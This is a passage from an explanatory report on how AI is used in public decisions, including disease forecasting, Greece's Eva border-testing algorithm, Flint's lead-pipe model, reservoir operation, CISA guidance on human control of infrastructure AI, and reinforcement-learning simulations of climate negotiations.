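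In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) used forecasts that Google shared to check how much such leakage mattered. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time was later revised. Where the revision was 1% or less, the AI and the ensemble scored the same. Where it was more than 25%, the AI scored 31% better than the ensemble. One forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28% of the AI's total advantage.

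Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak accounts for nearly all of the 11% gain. Their figures mostly support this, though the AI was also 8% better where the revision was only 1–5%, which seems a large gain for so small a revision. Either way, the 11% can't be used to estimate what a health department would have gained by using the system that winter. The leak probably also improved the AI's results against individual teams, which came from the same test.

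The live test is much stronger evidence. For *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026), Martinson, Brenner and colleagues submitted forecasts during the 2025–26 season, before anyone knew the outcome. Their ensemble of AI-written models matched or beat the CDC ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. The paper has not been peer reviewed and shares several authors with the Google study. But Bracher and Funk, who had found the flaw in the earlier test, accept the result and report that the system ranked first for all three diseases. They also point out that rankings can change a lot from year to year, and this test covered one season.

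In practice, AI may help more by saving labour than by improving accuracy. Expert teams take a long time to build and adjust a model, so few counties have their own. A system that writes a decent model by itself could give more counties one, or produce a first model for a new disease. It still needs human work to start from, much as ECMWF's AI needs its physics-based system. In the 2025 study, the AI wrote many of its models from descriptions of methods that the hub's teams had invented.

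### Testing travellers in Greece

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only about one arrival in six for COVID-19. The government used Eva, an algorithm that learned from each day's results where to send the next tests, instead of choosing travellers at random as it had planned. Eva ran from August to October at 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain how they built it in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*.

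Travellers filled in a form at least a day before arrival, giving their country and region, age group and gender. Eva sorted them into types, which in practice meant countries and a few regions, because age and gender never added enough to matter. It then estimated the infection rate for each type from the past two weeks of tests. The simplest estimate is the share of tests that came back positive, but this is nearly useless when only about two travellers in a thousand are infected and some countries send very few. Eva pulled each country's figure towards the average:

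$$\text{estimate} = \frac{S}{S+n}\,(\text{average rate}) + \frac{n}{S+n}\,(\text{country's own rate})$$

Here *n* is the number of recent tests for that country and *S* sets how much weight the average gets. If the average rate is 0.2% and *S* is 200, a country with one positive in 50 tests has a rate of 2% but an estimate of only about 0.6%. A country with 100 positives in 5,000 tests also has a rate of 2%, but its estimate is 1.9% because 5,000 tests are enough evidence to believe the figure.

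Allocating every test to the countries with the highest estimated rates would catch the most infections that day. Within days, though, Eva would have no recent results from anywhere else and could miss a new outbreak there. It therefore gave extra priority to countries whose rates were uncertain, where a few tests would improve its estimates the most. Some officials thought these tests were a waste until the team showed them charts of how uncertain the estimates were.

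Another difficulty was that laboratories took one to two days to return results. A simpler algorithm would keep assigning tests to a country it had little data on until the first results came back, and might use thousands. Eva lowered its uncertainty estimate for a country as soon as it assigned a test, as if the expected result had already arrived, so a few tests were enough.

The team tried a more complicated machine-learning model but did not adopt it. When they added a single invented positive case from one country, the model's estimate for another country fell by 81% and its estimate for a third rose by 504%. Greece was using estimates of this kind to help decide entry rules for whole countries, so a minister might have had to explain such a jump to a foreign government.

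In the peak season of August and September, Eva caught an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. After the peak season, it caught 1.36 times as many. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says "up to 4 times", which is a maximum, not the seasonal average. Eva also caught 1.25 to 1.45 times as many in peak season as it would have using rules based on each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests, but only about 1.1 times as many afterwards.

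Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so all these ratios depend on estimates of what the other methods would have found. They also measure infections caught at the border, not infections prevented inside Greece, which went back into lockdown as the programme ended.

Lawyers, epidemiologists and policymakers met the designers to decide how detailed the data could be without compromising privacy, and Eva used grouped data that did not identify individuals. Eva calculated the day's tests each morning, but government officials made the larger decisions, such as whether everyone from a particular country must show a negative test, by weighing the estimates alongside other considerations. Epidemiologists on the national task force monitored the estimates daily, and the team designed every stage so that experts could apply their own judgement.

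### Two systems that measured the wrong thing

Eva used test results, which measure infection fairly directly. Many systems have to rely on a proxy, a quantity that is easier to record than what matters. Two well-known past failures in the United States show how relying on a proxy can go wrong.

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu activity from Google searches. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, reports that Google compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's flu figures and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures and at first agreed closely with them. But according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the system missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated that the peak came three weeks later than it did.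 *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness* reports that it also overestimated the height of that peak by more than 140%. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

With 50 million candidates, some searches will match the flu curve by luck, or because they also rise every winter. Even searches about flu do not come only from people who have it. Healthy people look it up when it is in the news, and people with other infections search for the same symptoms. Lazer and colleagues, in a 2014 critique quoted in *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?*, objected that most celebrated big data do not come from instruments designed for scientific measurement. Google built its search engine to answer questions, and nothing in it kept the link between searches and illness constant.

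*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the system probably doesn't deserve its reputation for failure, because the best-known study of its errors followed an unusually bad season. That may be fair to its average performance, but health departments need the estimates most in unusual seasons. Researchers now tend to treat search data as a supplement to official surveillance. The CDC's hub avoids much of the problem by forecasting reported hospital admissions and publicly scoring every team, so a decline in a model's accuracy is visible within weeks.

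The other failure involved a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, and its users treated cost as a measure of need. If two people are equally ill, but one sees specialists and runs up bills of $10,000 while the other can't get time off work and costs $6,000, the algorithm ranks the first as needier. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them and the algorithm gave them lower priority for help. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

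The algorithm did not use race as an input, so removing race from the data would have changed nothing. It also predicted costs well, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would have passed it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the actual health of patients with equal scores, for instance their number of chronic illnesses. An auditor with the scores and the medical records can run the same check without seeing the code. Choosing a better target is harder, because any replacement, such as the number of chronic illnesses or of avoidable emergency visits, favours some patients over others.

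### Schools and infections

Suppose a good model predicts that closing a city's schools for three weeks would keep 200 people out of hospital. The health minister still has to decide whether that is worth three weeks of lost teaching for 50,000 children. As with the cost-loss rule for flood warnings, the forecast can't determine whose losses count or how much. If the disease mostly threatens old people, they get most of the protection, while children and parents who can't work from home bear the losses.

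Greek officials faced a smaller version of this problem when they planned which laboratories would serve which ports. Adding delivery routes cost more but helped catch slightly more infections. Bastani and colleagues found the officials reluctant or unable to say how much money an infection was worth, so the team built a tool that showed the expected infections and the layout of routes side by side. The officials could then choose the plan they preferred without setting a monetary value.

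Their choice still implied a price for catching an infection. If officials turn down a plan that would catch ten more infections for an extra €50,000, they have valued catching each one at less than €5,000. The price hardly mattered in Greece, because going from 31 routes to 43 caught very few extra infections. With schools, both sides of the trade-off are large, so the public has a stronger claim to know what price its government is using.

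Researchers have trained algorithms on simulated epidemics to choose when to close schools. *Evaluating COVID-19 vaccine allocation policies using Bayesian m-top exploration* mentions work on COVID-19 that looks for the best trade-offs between conflicting goals. A government could use such results as a list of options, with the predicted infections and lost school days for each. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of such algorithms, found no case in which a lockdown or a limit on movement relied on an algorithm alone. The list would also omit anything left out of the simulation, such as the free lunches that some children miss when schools close, so teachers and parents should see it before the minister chooses.

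## What can AI do for water, power and transport systems?

AI comes closest to acting by itself in infrastructure, because the time to respond can be very short. A health minister usually has days to act on a forecast, but an engineer at a dam may have an hour, and the equipment that keeps a power grid stable has to respond within seconds. The best evidence that AI helps with infrastructure, however, comes from finding old water pipes, which is much slower work.

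### Planning, maintenance and control

Planning means deciding what to build and what rules to run it by, such as where a new wind farm should join the grid. It takes months or years, so people can challenge a bad plan before construction starts. Maintenance means choosing what to inspect or repair next, and a mistake can waste a crew's day or leave a failing part in place. Real-time control changes equipment while it runs, for instance by opening a floodgate or holding a traffic light on green, so a mistake can cause damage before anyone notices.

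Different kinds of AI suit different jobs in water, power and transport systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the American infrastructure security agency CISA, covers the computers that run physical equipment. It places predictive models close to the machines, where they spot faults or balance loads, and language models mostly in the business offices. In its worked example, a fictional company plans an AI that would predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, with a target of cutting downtime by 25%.

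### Finding lead pipes in Flint

Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to the Flint River to save money, and the badly treated water drew lead out of old pipes and into people's taps. The city then had to replace the lead service lines, the pipes connecting houses to the water main, without knowing which houses had them. *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*, by NRDC, an environmental group that later took the city to court, describes 45,000 index cards going back to 1910, many of them incomplete. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, report that many of the old records were wrong almost as often as they were right.

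Their team built a model that estimated the chance of lead at each home from property records, water tests and those unreliable cards. According to The Atlantic's *How Machine Learning Found Flint's Lead Pipes*, the best predictors were a home's age, value and location. By March 2016 the city had dug up the pipes of only 36 homes, far too few to learn from. So the team asked for cheap test digs across the city, made with jets of water instead of a backhoe, and fed the results back into the model. As with Greece's border tests, some digs went to places where the model's estimates were uncertain.

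Webb and colleagues also kept whole neighbourhoods out of the training data and tested the model on those. Houses next door to each other often have the same kind of pipe, so a model trained on one can easily predict the other.

The usual measure of success is the hit rate, the share of digs that find a hazardous pipe. In 2018 Flint hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, which stopped following the model's recommendations. MLive's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say* gives the figures for 2017, and WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning* gives those for 2018 through mid-December.

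| | 2017, with the model | 2018, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Homes dug | 8,833 | 10,531 |
| Hazardous pipes found | 6,228 | 1,567 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 15% |
| Cost per pipe replaced | about $6,300 | about $22,000 |

The last row follows from the prices that Webb and colleagues report. Contractors got $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. If *r* is the hit rate, each replacement costs

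$$5000 + 3000\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)$$

because the city pays for 1/*r* − 1 fruitless digs for every useful one. At 70% that is less than half a fruitless dig, and at 15% it is nearly six.

Records for individual voting precincts mostly rule out the explanation that the 2017 crews had taken the easy pipes and left the hard ones for AECOM. In the five precincts where the model expected the most lead, with predicted rates between 84% and 93%, AECOM dug only 74 holes all year and found lead in nearly all of them. It dug 1,565 holes in the five precincts it visited most, including 417 in one where it found no lead. The firm had the model's predictions at the time. When Flint went back to the model in 2019, the hit rate returned to about 70%, according to the researchers.

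This on-off-on sequence is better evidence than most cities have for any software they buy. But it comes from the people who built the model, and BlueConduit, the company that grew out of the work, has an interest in presenting the results favorably. BlueConduit puts the earlier hit rate at about 80%, which seems to fit the last months of 2017 better than the whole year. The dig records behind the comparison were public, however, and they include evidence that the model overpredicted lead in some areas. In the five most-dug precincts, its predictions implied about 300 lead pipes, but the crews found about 130.

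### Why Flint dropped the model

WaterWorld reports that residents had complained about crews replacing their neighbours' pipes but not theirs. Project managers would have struggled to tell a worried parent to trust a computer program. According to Water Online (2019), Mayor Karen Weaver told AECOM to check every house on selected blocks.

This was partly reasonable, because a family that learns its pipe is copper has learned something useful, even though the hit rate counts that dig as a failure. The hit rate also leaves out any lead pipes at homes the model rated as safe, because nobody digs there. A city could have a 90% hit rate while hundreds of families still drink water from lead pipes.

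These are good reasons to check every home eventually, but they don't justify starting with the homes least likely to have lead. While crews dug those 417 holes, nobody dug in a precinct where the model put the chance of lead at 93%. Water Online cites an analysis submitted to the court that found the 2018 method worse than picking homes at random. The mayor could have promised every household a check by a fixed date and used the model only to decide the order. That would have answered the complaint about fairness with much less harm to the people in danger.

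NRDC's lawsuit led to the publication of the dig records, which showed how badly the year had gone, and a settlement in March 2019 obliged the city to use the model again. This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, with a court as the forum. But it also depended on a number that anyone could compute from a list of digs, and few government systems have such a simple measure of failure.

### Ningbo's reservoirs

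Flint's crews could take a day over each house, but reservoir operators in Ningbo, a city in eastern China, have to decide during a storm how much water to release. Releasing too much may leave the city short of water later, while releasing too little may leave no room in the reservoir for the flood peak. Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026) reports that an AI model now gives them advice based on rainfall forecasts and current water levels, updated every five minutes. A linked platform shows the state of 16 reservoirs together. Human dispatchers still adjust the releases, but the model produces 288 sets of advice a day, and they may not be able to examine each one properly.

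Simulating one complete flood scenario for the river basin reportedly used to take five to ten minutes and now takes five to ten seconds. If so, operators could compare at least 30 release plans between updates, where before they could finish one at most. This would help because the rainfall forecast may be wrong, and careful operators want to know how each plan would turn out if it were.

Global Times isn't an independent source. It is a state newspaper relaying a report by the state broadcaster, which quoted an engineer from a local water planning institute. An author with the same name appears on a study of Ningbo's flood technology, *Smart Technological Urban Flood Management Strategies Is a “Must-Do” approach* (Chan, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which has not passed peer review. Global Times gives no figure for homes kept dry or water saved, or for how closely the fast model matches the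 slow one. The fast model is sixty times faster, but if it is also somewhat less accurate, it may not be an improvement.

### How much water is a home worth?

Suppose the software offers two plans for tonight's storm. Plan A holds the water back. It floods 40 homes and loses no stored water. Plan B releases water early, which floods only 10 homes but loses 20 million cubic metres that the city will want in the dry season. To rank the plans, the program needs a figure *w* for how much stored water, in millions of cubic metres, the city would give up to keep one home dry. Then

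$$\text{cost of A} = 40w, \qquad \text{cost of B} = 10w + 20$$

The two plans have equal totals when 30*w* = 20, or *w* ≈ 0.67. The software should recommend plan A if a home counts for less than about 0.67 million cubic metres, and plan B if it counts for more. With *w* at 0.6, plan A has the lower total, 24 against 26. With *w* at 0.7, plan B has the lower total, 27 against 28. Changing *w* from 0.6 to 0.7 would look minor in a configuration file, but it changes the number of flooded homes by 30.

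If the storm has only a 50% chance of arriving, and the released water is lost either way, plan B saves 15 homes on average, so the threshold for choosing it rises to a *w* of about 1.33. An engineer can calculate that threshold, but *w* itself is a political choice, like the losses in the council's flood decision, and the people who might go short of water are mostly not the people whose homes would flood. Leaving *w* out of the program doesn't avoid the choice, because a program that counts only flooded homes will empty the reservoir to save one home, and one that counts only stored water will never open the gates early. Global Times doesn't report what weight Ningbo uses or who chose it.

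### Wivenhoe Dam

A city might try to rank its goals in a written manual instead of weighting them. Wivenhoe Dam, which supplies water to Brisbane in Australia and protects it from floods, had such a manual in January 2011. According to the NSW Court of Appeal's summary in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the manual gave the highest priority to keeping the dam from failing, then to protecting urban areas, and the lowest to keeping downstream bridges above water. Four flood engineers decided how much water to release. They had forecasts and computer models but no AI, so the case is about people applying a written procedure under pressure.

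Even a clear ranking of homes above bridges doesn't specify how likely urban flooding must be before the engineers cut off a rural community. If any chance were enough, the bridges would close whenever the forecast looked bad. The *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2009), issued by Seqwater, the state-owned company that runs the dam, also listed keeping the reservoir full at the end of a flood among its aims.

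Extreme rain fell from 9 to 11 January. The reservoir rose so high that the engineers had to release huge amounts of water to save the dam, while the tributaries below it were also in flood. According to the NSW Supreme Court's *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the dam contributed between 39% and 51% of the peak flow at a gauge just above the city. Shepparton News reports that about 23,000 homes and businesses flooded. The victims complained that the engineers should have released water days earlier, when the rain was only forecast.

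### Eleven years of argument

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry's *Final report* (2012) found that the engineers had not complied with the manual and that the manual needed a thorough review. The inquiry asked the Crime and Misconduct Commission, the state's watchdog, to examine whether three of the engineers had committed an offence in their later accounts of what they did. A retired judge advised the watchdog that the manual contradicted itself. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, a case study of the incident, explains that the manual's flowchart for choosing among four strategies left out a limit on river flows that was included in the written description of one of them. An engineer following the flowchart could honestly believe he was using a strategy that the text ruled out. The watchdog found no evidence of an offence.

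A sporting goods shop then led a class action for more than 6,000 flood victims. In 2019 the trial judge found the engineers negligent. He held that the manual, which they had drafted themselves, required them to use rainfall forecasts in choosing a strategy, and that they had systematically failed to apply it. The victims' expert had simulated other ways of running the dam, and the judge accepted three of them as what a competent engineer would have done. He put half the liability on Seqwater and divided the rest between the state and SunWater, another state-owned operator.

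The state and SunWater agreed to pay A$440 million. Seqwater appealed and won in 2021. The appeal judges agreed that the engineers had to take forecasts into account, but they read the manual as a working document written by engineers for engineers. The engineers only had to act on a reasonable reading of it, even if a court might prefer another. The trial judge had assumed that engineers must choose a strategy by predicting how high the water would rise without releases, but the appeal judges found no such rule. They also applied a Queensland law that makes a public authority liable only for conduct so unreasonable that no authority could properly consider it reasonable. Under that test, departing from the manual was not enough to prove a breach.

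InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further challenge in April 2022, more than eleven years after the flood. The victims therefore had a settlement from two of the three defendants but nothing from the third, which owned the dam.

Software would have changed this argument without ending it. A program can't follow both a flowchart and a paragraph that contradicts it, so a programmer would have had to choose one. That choice might have exposed the contradiction years before the flood, or left it hidden in the code if the programmer told no one. A log of each recommendation would also have given the courts a better record of what the engineers knew on each day. But that record would have put pressure on the engineers to follow the software. If an engineer overrules it and homes flood, the rejected advice becomes the victims'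 best evidence, whereas following bad advice is easier to defend. Under a law like Queensland's, an authority that relied on software widely used elsewhere would probably be hard to sue.

### Settling the rule before the next flood

Queensland later tried to settle the trade-off through planning. The Queensland Department of Energy and Water Supply's *Wivenhoe and Somerset Dams Optimisation Study* (2014) simulated how the two dams would handle past and hypothetical floods under different operating rules. The study used conventional modelling, but an AI planner would do the same job. The department compared the rules by their effects on peak river flow, dam safety, bridges, erosion and the security of the water supply. It then expressed flood damage and the cost of replacing lost water in dollars, which amounts to choosing a value for *w* and showing how it was reached.

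According to the Queensland Government's *Flood mitigation studies and dam reviews*, officials asked the community for its views on the options, chose one called Alternative Urban 3, and wrote it into the manual in November 2014. The study's results are simulated, so they can't show how many homes the new rule has saved. But the public had a chance to object before the next big flood. After that flood, in February 2022, the law required Seqwater to report on how it had run the dams, and there was now a published rule to judge it against.

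### Keeping a way back to manual control

Neither Flint nor Ningbo lets AI move equipment by itself. CISA advises operators to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", since they can invent plausible but false information. Under its guidance, people remain responsible for safety.

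Some systems must make adjustments within seconds, too quickly for a person to approve each one, so the approval has to come earlier. Engineers can set limits at which the system must stop and wait for a person. For example, a dam's software might move a gate freely as long as the outflow stays below the level that floods the first bridge, but need an engineer's consent to go further. CISA suggests safety thresholds of this kind, along with readings from separate sensors, so that the AI and the person checking it don't both rely on one faulty gauge.

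CISA also wants AI systems to fall back to manual operation or conventional automation when their performance drops below a set threshold. An operator can take over a reservoir by hand, but nobody can balance a power grid by hand from second to second, so a grid that used AI for this would have to keep its conventional automatic controls working.

Manual control is a fallback only if staff still know how to do it, and those who rely on AI may lose the skill. CISA recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a temperature reading or their own senses. False alarms also wear staff down. Suppose a system watches 1,000 pumps of which 5 are about to fail, catches all 5, and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones. It sends about 25 alerts, of which 20 are false, and a crew that has opened up 20 sound pumps may respond more slowly to the next alert. CISA tells operators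 to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, because a 2% error rate seems low even when most alerts are false.

Other recommendations concern access and suppliers. Operators should send data out to the AI without giving it, or anyone who hacks it, a permanent route back into the controls. Contracts should let the operator switch AI features off, and buyers should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. All the recommendations are voluntary, unlike the duties that the EU's AI Act will place on some infrastructure systems.

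## Could AI coordinate responses across sectors and borders?

Most of the systems described so far do one job for one authority. Flint's model used one city's records, and Ningbo's software covers one river basin. The most ambitious proposal is to join such systems across sectors and borders. This takes a lot of work but is possible when the partners already want the same thing. AI can do much less if their goals differ, because even an excellent forecast doesn't change the incentives of a country that benefits from leaving the work to others.

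### What joining systems requires

If a heatwave threatens a city's power supply, officials may want a list of the homes where somebody relies on a dialysis machine and the electricity may fail. The hospital files patients by health number and the power company files customers by meter number, so somebody has to match both to an address. If each match is right 95% of the time, both are right for only about 90% of patients, and a list of 1,000 would have about 100 errors. The records also need compatible formats and reporting schedules. If the hospital reports weekly and the power company every few minutes, a two-day crisis may hardly show in the hospital's figures.

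The hospital may not be legally allowed to share patients' names. It could share the number of patients on each street, which is enough to decide where to put a generator but not which homes to visit. If a street has only one patient, even the number may identify that person. The law on what a hospital may share in an emergency differs between countries.

The models also have to pass on their uncertainty, because an average can leave out the dangerous possibility, as it can in forecasts of record heat. A power model that received only the average temperature might predict no blackout, even if temperatures at the high end of the forecast would cause one.

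Passing on probabilities only partly solves this. The power model might give a 30% chance of a blackout, and the hospital's model a 30% chance of full emergency wards. A planner who treats these risks as independent will multiply them and get a 9% chance of both. But if the same extreme heat would cause both, the true chance is 30%. To estimate the combined risk correctly, both models have to run on the same set of weather scenarios, such as the members of a forecast ensemble, and the planner has to compare the results run by run.

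Finally, somebody needs the authority to act. RAND's housing scenario has a single county policymaker who can choose among the options. If one agency's power station needs river water that another agency has promised to farmers, there may be no official who can decide for both. Software can reveal the conflict earlier, but the agencies still have to reach an agreement or find a government that can overrule them both.

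### Destination Earth

The European Union is building something close to a joined system for climate and weather through Destination Earth, which aims to create a digital replica of the Earth by 2030. The European Commission leads the programme, and ECMWF, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the weather satellite organisation EUMETSAT carry it out. It has two digital twins so far, one for extreme weather and one for adapting to climate change.

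CSC, the Finnish computing centre that coordinates the climate twin, reports that it has simulated the world's climate from 1990 to 2049 with three different models. The grid spacing is about 5 kilometres, compared with roughly 100 in existing global simulations. The twin can also show how a real event, such as a record heatwave or a devastating flood, would unfold in a world 2 °C warmer, according to ECMWF's *Destination Earth moves into its third phase* (2026). Other software turns the results into indicators for water management, renewable energy and wildfire risk, although CSC had yet to release those datasets when it announced the climate simulations.

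Much of this is conventional simulation, not AI. ECMWF and its partners have developed machine-learning components for the land, ocean, sea ice, waves and rivers, and plan to couple them into a single AI model during the phase that runs to June 2028.

There is little evidence yet about how the twins affect decisions. ESA's *Europe’s digital Earth gets ready to grow user community* (2026) reports more than 5,000 users and more than 30 services, but the user count doesn't show whether someone looked at one map or used the twins to redesign a reservoir. None of ECMWF, ESA or CSC names a public decision that changed because of the twins. Jenni Kontkanen, CSC's coordinator, says the "next critical step" is getting people to make full use of the data.

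Destination Earth's first operational climate simulations came out only in 2026, so it is understandable that the system has not yet been shown to improve decisions. *The Destination Earth digital twin for climate change adaptation* (Doblas-Reyes, Thober and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and went through open peer review, which is some reason to trust the engineering. Showing that the system improves decisions would take a different kind of study, such as comparing flood plans that similar cities drew up with and without the data.

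### Cooling centres

The twin's "what-if" scenarios change the simulated climate and model the resulting weather. A mayor is more likely to ask what would happen if the city opened more cooling centres, and a model that accurately forecasts hospital admissions may still mispredict the effect of opening them.

Suppose the city has put its cooling centres in the districts with the oldest and poorest residents. During heatwaves, these districts average 12 admissions per 10,000 people, and the other districts average 6. A model trained on the records will learn that districts with cooling centres have twice the admission rate. This helps officials decide where to station ambulances tomorrow, but they could wrongly conclude from it that closing the centres would reduce admissions.

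Perhaps those districts would have had 16 admissions without the centres, in which case the centres prevent a quarter of them. The 16 isn't in the records, because nobody can observe the same district on the same day both with and without its centre. Records from ten times as many districts would make the 12 and the 6 more precise, but the 16 would still be unknown. Linking the records to water and electricity data might improve the forecasts again, but it wouldn't provide the missing number either.

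Data on how officials chose the districts would let an analyst compare places whose residents are equally old and poor. Better still, the city could list districts with equal need for a centre and choose at random which gets the next one. International policies are harder to test this way. Governments tend to close borders when an outbreak is already frightening, so closures coincide with bad outbreaks in the records whether or not closures work.

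### Ten countries that would all gain

Now suppose that everyone knows exactly what every policy would do. Ten identical countries are each deciding whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 and gives each of the ten countries, including that one, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 3 = 7.

Consider the choice of one country when *k* of the others cut:

$$\text{gain if it cuts} = k + 1 - 3 = k - 2, \qquad \text{gain if it does not} = k$$

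Whatever the others do, a country is better off by 2 if it doesn't cut. If the other nine cut, it gets 7 by joining them and 9 by free-riding, which means benefiting from their cuts without making its own. All ten countries face the same choice, so none of them cuts and they all get 0.

A better forecast won't help in this example, because nobody lacks information. Suppose scientists had estimated the benefit at between 0.5 and 1.5, and AI narrowed the estimate to exactly 1. The benefit would still be well below the cost of 3. A forecast would change a country's decision only if it showed that the country's own benefit was above 3, as it might be for a low-lying state.

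Countries have unequal stakes in cooperating on climate. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes a two-region model by Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas in which failing to cooperate lowers economic output in both regions, especially the Tropics. With better estimates of that loss, the Tropics would learn how much they need a deal, but the other region would also learn that it can hold out for longer.

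Some cooperation is possible without anyone to enforce it. Four of the ten countries could agree that each will cut as long as the other three do. Each would get 4 − 3 = 1 instead of 0. If one left, the other three would only break even by continuing, so they could credibly threaten to stop. If they stopped, the country that left would be back at 0.

A fifth country has no reason to join, because it gets 4 outside the agreement without contributing and would get 5 − 3 = 2 inside. If all ten signed, they could not credibly threaten to scrap the agreement if one left, because the remaining nine would still gain 6 each by keeping it. With four members, the ten countries gain 28 in total, far less than the 70 they would gain if all ten took part.

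Information helps a little, because each of the four countries has to know whether the others are keeping their word, and satellites that detect methane leaks can expose some kinds of cheating. But detecting cheating doesn't give the fifth country a reason to join.

### Where AI could help most

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the result, which is a good guide to where AI could help. Some goods depend on the single best effort, so one country or institution can provide them for everyone. An open weather model is close to this, because once ECMWF has built it, others can run it without repeating the work. Other goods require coordination, such as a common format for hospital records. Each country gains by doing what the rest do, so these goods need an agreement but little policing.

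Some international responses are only as effective as the least capable country's. A disease can survive an eradication campaign in the one country that can't vaccinate its children, and an outbreak may start somewhere with no clinic and no newspaper for WHO's software to scan. AI might find the likely gap, but filling it takes nurses and money. Richer countries have a selfish reason to provide them, which makes cooperation easier here than on cutting emissions.

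Mutual restraint is harder to coordinate. Countries may all be safer if none bans vaccine exports during a pandemic, but each will be tempted to keep its own supply. Monitoring would reveal a ban but might not prevent one.

Emissions depend on aggregate effort, the total of what everyone does, as in the example of the ten countries. AI might do more by making clean technology cheaper than by coordinating countries. If the cost of a cut fell from 3 to 0.9, each country would gain by cutting emissions even if no other country did, and they would hardly need a treaty.

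### Simulated negotiations

Researchers also use AI to simulate climate negotiations. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents RICE-N, a model of the climate and the world economy in which each region is a learning agent. The agents negotiate and then choose their economic and climate policies. They learn by reinforcement, trying actions over many simulated runs and gradually favouring those that earn a higher reward.

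The team tested one protocol for deals between pairs of regions and another for a climate club, inspired partly by taxes on imports made with high emissions. Both reduced warming significantly compared with no negotiation, with a small loss of production. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the choice of protocol materially changed the results even though the underlying economy was the same.

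A simulation can show states cooperating only because the program prevents them from breaking agreements. *AI4GCC* (2023), a critique of an earlier version of RICE-N, objects to "action masking", in which the program deletes any choice that would break a deal. For example, an agent that picks its effort at random from 0 to 10 would average 5. If the program removed every choice below 6, the same agent would average 8 and appear cooperative, though it had learned nothing. The critique also found that tariffs in that version did not affect the reward of the state they targeted. The 2025 version may have fixed these faults, but the objection to action masking applies to any simulation that makes it impossible to break an agreement.

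In the ten-country example, a fine of more than 2 for failing to cut would make every country cut. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) tested fines in a newer model that lets countries break their promises. It simulated four identical countries from 2016 to 2085. Each year the countries proposed deals in pairs, covering only methane, and accepted or rejected them. They then chose how much to do about energy, methane and land use. Countries paid a fine if they did less than they had agreed.

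As in the ten-country example, free-riders benefited. When the researchers started with equal efforts from all four and then reduced the effort of one, its costs fell by 0.09 in the model's own units, while costs for each of the others rose by 0.09. The next table gives the results with moderate climate damage, as ranges over three runs. The costs combine climate damage and policy but exclude the fines.

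| Fine for breaking a deal | Total cost to the four countries | Peak warming (°C) | Deals broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2–89.5 | 1.54–1.56 | Not applicable |
| Low | 85.1–85.9 | 1.47–1.48 | 5–15 of 69 |
| Medium | 85.3–85.6 | 1.47 | None |
| High | 85.7–88.5 | 1.47–1.48 | None |

Deals without fines did worse than having all four countries make equal efforts, which cost 87.1, while deals with low or medium fines did better. With high fines, the countries avoided ambitious promises, and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that a harsh penalty discourages participation.

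This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Peak warming was practically the same with high fines as with medium ones. The damage was in the costs, where the best run with high fines was still nearly as good as the others. Three runs are too few to tell how often the bad result would occur.

The program also imposed the fines. No government or court collects such fines under the Paris Agreement, which relies on countries reporting their pledges and reviewing one another's progress. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues acknowledge this and call their model a proof of concept. They also made all the countries identical, which removes the differences in wealth and power that dominate real talks.

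Other models also rest on strong assumptions. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that its agents cooperate. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) states that its choice of learning algorithm was arbitrary and directly affects the outcome.

Simulated agents can show that a proposed treaty has a loophole, because an agent seeking reward may find it before a government does. They can also show that one rule works better than another under stated assumptions. They can't show that real countries would behave the same way, because the agents replay the same decades many times until they find a strategy that works, while a government gets one attempt and may lose an election before it finishes.

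### Data, computers and pathogens

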